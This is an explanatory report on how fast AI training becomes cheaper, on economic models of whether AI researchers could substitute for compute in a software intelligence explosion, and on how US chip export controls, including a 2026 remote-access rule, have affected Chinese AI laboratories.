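The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an ability falls once some model has reached it. For each of several scores on a combined index of tests, the author picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line,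 and about 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each estimate covers. The 2024 paper leaves out everything after pre-training, while MIRI's figure includes reinforcement learning and the reasoning models it produced. Those models need less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer. Developers also tune newer models to well-known tests, which makes catching up look easier than it is.

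Followers also benefit from distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate.

The rest of the gap is probably noise. Epoch AI points out that each line in a catch-up analysis is based on only a handful of models, and that some lines imply savings of 30,000-fold a year. The 2024 statistical method also has a weakness, because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good techniques at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption progress could be up to nine times slower. A researcher who worked on the 2024 estimate and wrote the Epoch post now guesses that progress is tenfold a year for all training together.

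GPT-6 Astra's training run would occupy about 108,000 H100s for nine months, so a developer with 1,000 H100s would need about 108 times as many to match it. The last column shows how long software improvements would take to close that gap if each rate continued and applied equally at every scale.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Stated range | Years until 1,000 H100s could match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
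| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast) | 1.1 to 1.7 |

By then OpenAI will have had the same years to improve its methods, with far more chips to use them on.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

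Software improvements probably don't reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute the models needed without it. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. A modern Transformer with all the tested improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before 2017. This is less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because the improvements overlap.

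Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts models, the total gain for small models is about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues think that the Transformer accounts for most of the difference, because its advantage grows with compute. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger. Let f(C) be the factor by which the new method cuts a training budget C that the old method needs. Setting the two losses equal gives

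$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If p and q are equal, the saving is the same for everyone. If q is 25% larger than p, the exponent is 0.2, so the saving roughly quadruples with every thousandfold increase in compute.

In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. If that trend holds up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, an early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters more at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into larger models, and the later "Chinchilla" recipe moved much of it into more text, which saves another 3.7-fold at that budget. All other changes contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the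 two that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total software gain since 2012 could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law, a doubling of computing power every two years, would give in a decade.

Epoch AI doubts that such small experiments can support such a large extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure requires extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The experiments also leave out improvements in data and any innovations after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two large changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the slopes is 25% wider or narrower, but it would be a bigger problem if the trend changes somewhere in those five orders of magnitude.

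"Small" here means amounts like 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs in 25 seconds. A cluster of 1,000 reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about nine hours, so it already gets nearly the full benefit of the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe. The finding matters to the cluster's owner mainly if newer improvements also depend on scale. If they do, with an exponent of 0.2, a rival with 108 times as much compute would get about 2.5 times as large a saving from the same discovery, which would widen the gap without making it hopeless.

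Developers without large clusters may find it harder to discover software improvements than to use them. An improvement that is valuable at 10²⁶ FLOP can look modest in a small trial, and Gundlach and colleagues think some could even make small models worse. A developer limited to small trials might therefore test such an idea and reject it. The Transformer spread because Google published it, but leading companies now publish much less about their methods, so a developer short of chips cannot count on reading about the next major improvement.

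The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that software improves at a set yearly rate. Mixture-of-experts Transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because developers keep training larger ones, but their advantage over a plain Transformer stays at twofold. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so some of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may have come from a few inventions whose advantage grew with scale. A country whose compute stopped growing would miss out on that part of the gain.

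Better data is the main rival explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should use compute a million times more efficiently. Epoch AI doubts that differences in design alone could explain such a gain, and thinks much of it comes from cleaner text and from text that other models wrote for training. It also notes that models improved in the last year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by inventions whose benefits depend on scale. If data accounts for most of the gain, the outlook for small clusters is better, because good data also helps small training runs. But data costs money, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice problems for reinforcement learning.

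### Could AI researchers replace chips?

People found these improvements, and there are only so many people who can. AI systems that do research could multiply that labour, perhaps enough to make up for scarce compute. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function. One common form, with constant elasticity of substitution, gives research effort F from research compute K and labour L:

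$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula is undefined and its limit, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, replaces it.

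Suppose the two inputs, compute and labour, have equal weights and both start at 1. AI then raises labour to 100 while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Calculation | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5/100)⁻¹ | about 2 |
| 1 | 100^0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² | about 30 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 0.5, a million times the labour would not quite double the research effort, because researchers would be waiting for chips. If σ is 2, the same chips support far more research, and adding labour keeps increasing the research effort without limit.

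Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function inside an equation for the speed at which algorithms improve:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find in proportion to what researchers already know. If λ is below 1, people or AIs working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, ten times the effort makes progress only about three times as fast.

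Research labour can then grow without new chips, because better algorithms let the same inference chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and the extra copies improve the algorithms further. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this loop. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion happens whenever φ + λ is also above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be above 1. They find that implausible because human researchers would then produce an explosion without AI.

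### Two answers from the same laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They measured how strongly the laboratories responded by using more compute per employee:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

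Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The estimated slope of the line, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. By that estimate, labour substitutes easily for compute. If labour and compute are weighted equally, 100 times the labour would raise research effort about 35-fold.

However, a FLOP yields less knowledge than it did in 2014. A laboratory that wants to know how a method behaves in its largest model needs experiments of nearly that size, which now take far more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which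 would mean that adding labour without more large experiments achieves nothing.

Both results come from the same trend, in which laboratories have spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in FLOP, its price fell relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more that their spending on it rose, as one would expect if compute can replace people's work. If it is measured in frontier experiments, the price rose faster than wages and laboratories still paid it, as one would expect if nothing else can replace those experiments.

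The data are not good enough to show which version is right. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. The most serious problem is that the authors had no yearly figures for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is probably also much too low, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments.

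The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, although the paper describes its results as qualitatively similar in every check. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation also changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is a reason to take the need for large experiments seriously, but 27 observations with an assumed ratio cannot show that σ is zero.

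### The case against a bottleneck

Critics of the compute bottleneck argument reply, in Whitfill and Wu's account, that more and better thinking can get more out of a fixed supply of chips. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and learn more from small trials. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how very capable AI could transform society, has summarised the dispute.

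The last possibility, that AI could predict large results from small experiments better than people do, matters most for a developer with few chips. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat this factor as fixed, so it doesn't affect their conditions. If AI researchers were better than people at these predictions, the factor would grow with the quality of the AI, and the same chips would allow more useful experiments. But evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small trials tend to miss the most valuable inventions, and nobody has measured whether AI can do better.

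Forethought's calculations suggest that an explosion is possible. They rely on the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If this number is above 1, each round of progress is more than enough to drive the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Davidson, and an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Eth and Davidson also point out that existing estimates assume software progress of only threefold a year. If the true rate were tenfold, the same calculation would give returns about twice as high. But a higher rate that depends on ever larger training runs would not continue under a freeze on chips, and Epoch AI leaves open which of these two corrections is bigger.

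### Doing more tasks, or doing them cheaply

The usual calculation of returns treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research centre GovAI, thinks this is implausible because no number of first-year students could replace the lead researcher behind the first GPT models. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

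An intelligence explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks that only people can do still limit the speed of the whole project. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but a fixed number of chips leaves less compute for each one.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. In his figures, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. He divides the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 and 0.86, and gets a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to software, since more chips would not be available, and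 gets a return of 3.45.

Both results are sensitive to uncertain inputs. The 60% figure depends on the share of research that consists of long tasks, which he infers from METR's test suite, where only 15 of the tasks with measured human times take longer than four hours. When he varied all the inputs within their published ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, and its rate of growth was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

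His figure for efficiency is an average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of using open-weight models, which alone would give a return of about 1.4. A sixth goes to the efficiency gains estimated by Gundlach and colleagues that do not depend on scale. These grow by only about 9% a year and alone would give a return of 0.1, far too low for an explosion. They are gains in training, while the model is about the efficiency of running AI researchers, so they can't directly replace the price data. But the low return shows how much the result depends on whether efficiency would keep improving with a fixed supply of chips.

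In this model, the condition for an explosion does not depend on the number of chips. A laboratory with a tenth as many would start with fewer AI researchers and progress more slowly, but it would eventually reach an explosion if the two returns stayed above 1. However, the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which Tadepalli himself calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It therefore shows what AI labour could do if that compute never ran short, but for a developer with few chips, it is likely to run short first.

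*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026) also distinguishes capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how research output responds to each, without modeling the underlying tasks in detail. This method requires fewer assumptions than his but makes less use of past data, so it would benefit particularly from better measurements from inside laboratories.

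### What the laboratories have recorded

Such measurements have begun to appear, mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken it over. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the categories or, as Tadepalli notes, use them to measure capability directly.

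OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that a person had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

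A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but it does not mean that research has sped up by a similar amount. In Tadepalli's model, the most that AI can add when it does a share α of the tasks, even with unlimited inference compute, is

$$\frac{\bar{R}}{L} = (1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here R̄ is the highest possible research capacity and L is the capacity of the human staff alone. If Claude could do 26% of the tasks without any help, and σ were 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times the output of people alone. If tasks could not replace one another at all, it would be 1.35 times. Work that still needs supervision adds less. If Claude could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.61 would be several hundred times the output of people alone, so automating the last tasks matters much more than automating the first quarter.

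The main outside check is METR's study of Anthropic. METR concluded that AI's help was the main cause of the company's acceleration, but Tadepalli disputes this and attributes more than half of the acceleration to experiment compute. If he is right, extra chips have so far contributed more than extra AI labour, even at a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research.

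## What happened to Chinese laboratories cut off from chips?

US export controls come close to an experiment on how far a shortage of chips holds laboratories back, because they restrict the supply to some laboratories and not others. According to a report in the Hindustan Times, China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy but is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep China short of those chips. Some have got past the controls from the start, so China's large laboratories have had fewer American chips than their rivals but have never had to do without them.

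### Four years of controls

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that grants export licences.

At first, a chip needed an export licence only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it in China for about seven months. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The rules also covered chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. Chinese AI companies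 had been ordering chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and then loosened the controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export H200 chips to China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has better memory. The exporter must show that no American customer will wait longer as a result, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what US customers receive.

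Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. A Hindustan Times analysis of the new controls reports that China has effectively blocked imports of the H200 so that its companies will buy domestic chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. China's shortage is therefore partly its government's choice, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

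### A limit of 12 million

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and much of the computing power went to customers in China. BIS closed this route with a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule followed a scandal at Nvidia that briefly forced out its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

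US government documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to say AI, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people, since the rule, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), refers to "SI tools" that recommend products to shoppers.

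The rule sets its limit in total processing performance (TPP), a score for a chip's peak speed:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 can do about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It does twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the score stays the same.

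Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that the centre gives, or will give, companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts that threshold into a number of chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
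| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A company running 757 H100s for nine months at 40% of peak speed could complete a training run of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of GPT-4's training compute and less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's. A Chinese company that stays under the limit can still train useful models on rented chips, but not models near the current frontier.

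The limit covers everything a data centre provides to such customers, and separate sites that pool their work over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings and linking them. It can apparently still rent from ten unconnected providers, which would help with small experiments and serving users, but not with a single large training run.

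Sellers must obtain the data centre's own checks on who rents from it and who owns those renters. If the data centre will not provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs permission even for chips it already has, according to the other National Law Review (2026) article on the rule. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, and VOA gives the deadline as 17 February 2027.

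To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the supplier reports the shipment. It also leaves foreign factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use a data centre in Virginia to rent the chips it can no longer rent in Malaysia, though ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will address this.

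The rule may also exceed the bureau's legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which has not passed. BIS now says its 2023 rule already applied wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and tells companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable.

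Enforcement is just as uncertain. BIS has not named any criteria for granting data-centre licences, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly, because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang a week after the rule came out.

### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

People who doubt that chip controls can work usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. A data centre with 760 H800s, the new limit, would need about 150 days for the same training.

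DeepSeek saved compute by designing V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. DeepSeek wrote software that moves data between chips while they calculate, so the H800's slow links delay them less.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the 6ND rule puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 was impressive, but a reduction of this size was consistent with the trend in software progress. Even the slowest of the main estimates of that trend, 2.7-fold a year, predicts a nearly sixfold reduction over the 21 months between the two models. V3 also beat GPT-4 on most tests, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than that estimate implies.

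DeepSeek priced its chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. American companies were spending tens of millions on a model, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. After people noticed the difference, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025.

The $5.6 million is the rental price of the final training run for DeepSeek's V3. Buying the cluster would have cost tens of millions of dollars. The figure leaves out salaries, data and, as DeepSeek's report acknowledges, all the earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out the further training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model whose release set off the panic. If DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, most of it went to experiments, and the final run used only a small part of the compute the company needed.

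V3 is better evidence of how little compute a capable laboratory needs to catch up than of how much it needs to lead. Astra's training run was about 300 times as large as V3's. The H800s were also American chips, which Nvidia had designed to meet the rules then in force.

### Where China's computing power comes from

The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, estimates China's total chip supply at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that about 1 million of the current supply is rented abroad, and that before the new rule the institute expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips make up another fifth, so rented and smuggled chips together provide more than two-fifths of the supply.

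ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training frontier models, because they sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones. In April it put their share of the total at more than a third, so such figures are rough. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. No Chinese company can buy those chips legally, so the laboratories must have rented them or used smuggled ones.

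Smuggling is even harder to measure. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Errors in the customs data could explain part of the difference.

Sales that investigators can trace to a named chip are tiny by comparison. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American non-profit C4ADS, tracks chips through university purchases, shipments across South-East Asia and companies with hidden owners. According to Tom's Hardware, the university purchases in the latest period came to 56 chips worth $1.7 million, and the shipments between 2022 and 2025 were worth $13.4 million. The companies with hidden owners account for larger sums, and one such importer,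 already under US scrutiny, brought in $4.6 billion of chips. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a third of China's AI compute is smuggled, well above the Institute for Progress's estimate of a fifth.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun using technology to track where its chips are. If the tracking works, Chinese companies could lose much of their smuggled supply soon after losing their rented chips.

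### Slower releases

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times the size.

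Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training compute abroad. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, and it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for chips to rent in Europe, although the rule applies there too.

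Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that the company will train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. To free chips for training, it has also restricted its chatbot since mid-November, for example by limiting the length of the documents it accepts.

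Some of the compute shortage predates the rule. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, soon after it released Kimi K3, and in October it apologised for tight usage limits. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say that research slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly for lack of compute. This evidence concerns the earlier controls, under which companies could still rent compute abroad.

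### Six and a half months behind

Before the new rule, China's best models were about six and a half months behind American models on dozens of tests, according to 80,000 Hours. That gap is small given that China's rivals have about 16 times as much training compute.

By the Institute for Progress's analysis, which Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises, the difference in compute alone would put China about 13 months behind. Distillation from American models recovers about half of that. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If both countries' training compute and methods improve at the same rate, the lag in years is

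$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

R is the ratio of the two countries' training compute, and g is the factor by which compute and better methods together improve training each year. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 2.7-fold, g is 13.5, and a 16-fold compute advantage corresponds to a lag of about 13 months. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, g is 30 and the lag is ten months.

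The same formula gives a rough forecast for the new rule. If China lost a third of its frontier-usable compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lag would grow by about two months. ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months refers to a lead in compute. Excluding rented chips lowers the Institute for Progress's totals to about 3.6 million H100-equivalents now and 6 million at the end of 2027. At that pace, China would return to its present 4.6 million in roughly half a year. Better software would offset part of the loss, so the delay to China's models should be shorter.

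The forecast treats China as one laboratory with one pool of chips, but Moonshot expects a delay of at least six months because it depends on rented chips far more than the average company. It also cannot just borrow from ByteDance or Alibaba, which are short of compute themselves.

Chinese laboratories haven't had time to train a flagship model under the new rule, so nobody has measured the gap since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, expects it to grow to as much as nine months. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027, which would mean a gap of seven to nine months. Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, replied that it wouldn't take that long.

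### Chips or distillation?

It is unclear how much the rule on rented chips contributed to the delays, because American laboratories began blocking distillation at about the same time. Anthropic reported in September nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. A person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that the new safeguards have slowed Moonshot down, and that it has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

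Zhipu missed its November date partly because of the safeguards, and the rule had been in force for less than two weeks when the month ended. Reuters's sources connect part of the delay with the rule, but that part is a forecast, as are Moonshot's longer interval and the later dates for Tencent's models.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of model development. Developers use answers from a stronger model mainly to refine a model they already have, so blocking distillation should slow intermediate releases first. A shortage of rented chips should mostly affect pre-training, and therefore the flagship models of 2027. If so, most of the rule's effect has yet to appear.

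If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, the safeguards could matter more than the rule. Completely effective safeguards would double China's lag from six and a half months to 13, while losing rented chips would add about two months by the formula above. Neither measure will be completely effective, but the comparison suggests that a longer lag in 2027 would be weak evidence that chip controls work unless somebody can separate the two effects.

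The large companies' stockpiles also make the rule's effect harder to see. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold many advanced Nvidia chips and will get first access to the best domestic ones, and a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, where the Chinese government could let them through. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have smaller reserves. They make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money, so a delay that Alibaba could absorb might ruin one of them, though the cause would be partly financial.

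### A lasting barrier or a delay?

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese laboratories have good researchers and efficient methods, yet their engineers still complain of too few chips. Companies would not have smuggled chips or built an industry in Malaysia to rent computing power if compute mattered little. Domestic production is also small. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships. SMIC, the factory Huawei relies on, cannot get the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started to produce a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

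Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese companies a reason to solve these problems. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That share could rise just because fewer foreign chips arrive, so it is weak evidence of how much compute China will have. Huawei has also brought forward a training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Huang and other critics argue that China would be easier to influence if it still depended on American technology. Supporters reply that the Chinese government had already decided to end that dependence, regardless of what the United States did.

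DeepSeek's V5 will be a better test than market shares. Huawei has installed many of its chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI, the site has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 is rated at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so the site has the equivalent of roughly 105,000, almost exactly what a nine-month training run the size of Astra's would need. China may therefore already have enough domestic hardware in one place to train a model at today's frontier, if one developer could use the whole site and the chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's.

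It is not yet known whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out. Success would show that foreign controls can no longer prevent a Chinese company from training a model of a given size, but it would not give China enough chips to compete with American companies that run many such jobs at once and serve hundreds of millions of users.

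The controls look more successful at preserving an American lead than at keeping an ability out of China. The lead can last as long as American compute grows at least as fast as Chinese compute. But if some danger begins once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, a country that is 13 months behind will still reach that level, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare.

The rule has changed very little for companies that use finished models. Jia Zijian, who founded the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few firms building AI applications train their own models, and that those that do "don't need very high-end computing power".

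## How soon do frontier abilities reach small computers?

People who want to misuse a model, like firms that only use finished ones, don't need a large cluster, but somebody with one usually has to build the model first. How long they wait for a model depends on how fast training gets cheaper, and on whether anyone with a large cluster gives a model away or lets one leak or be stolen.

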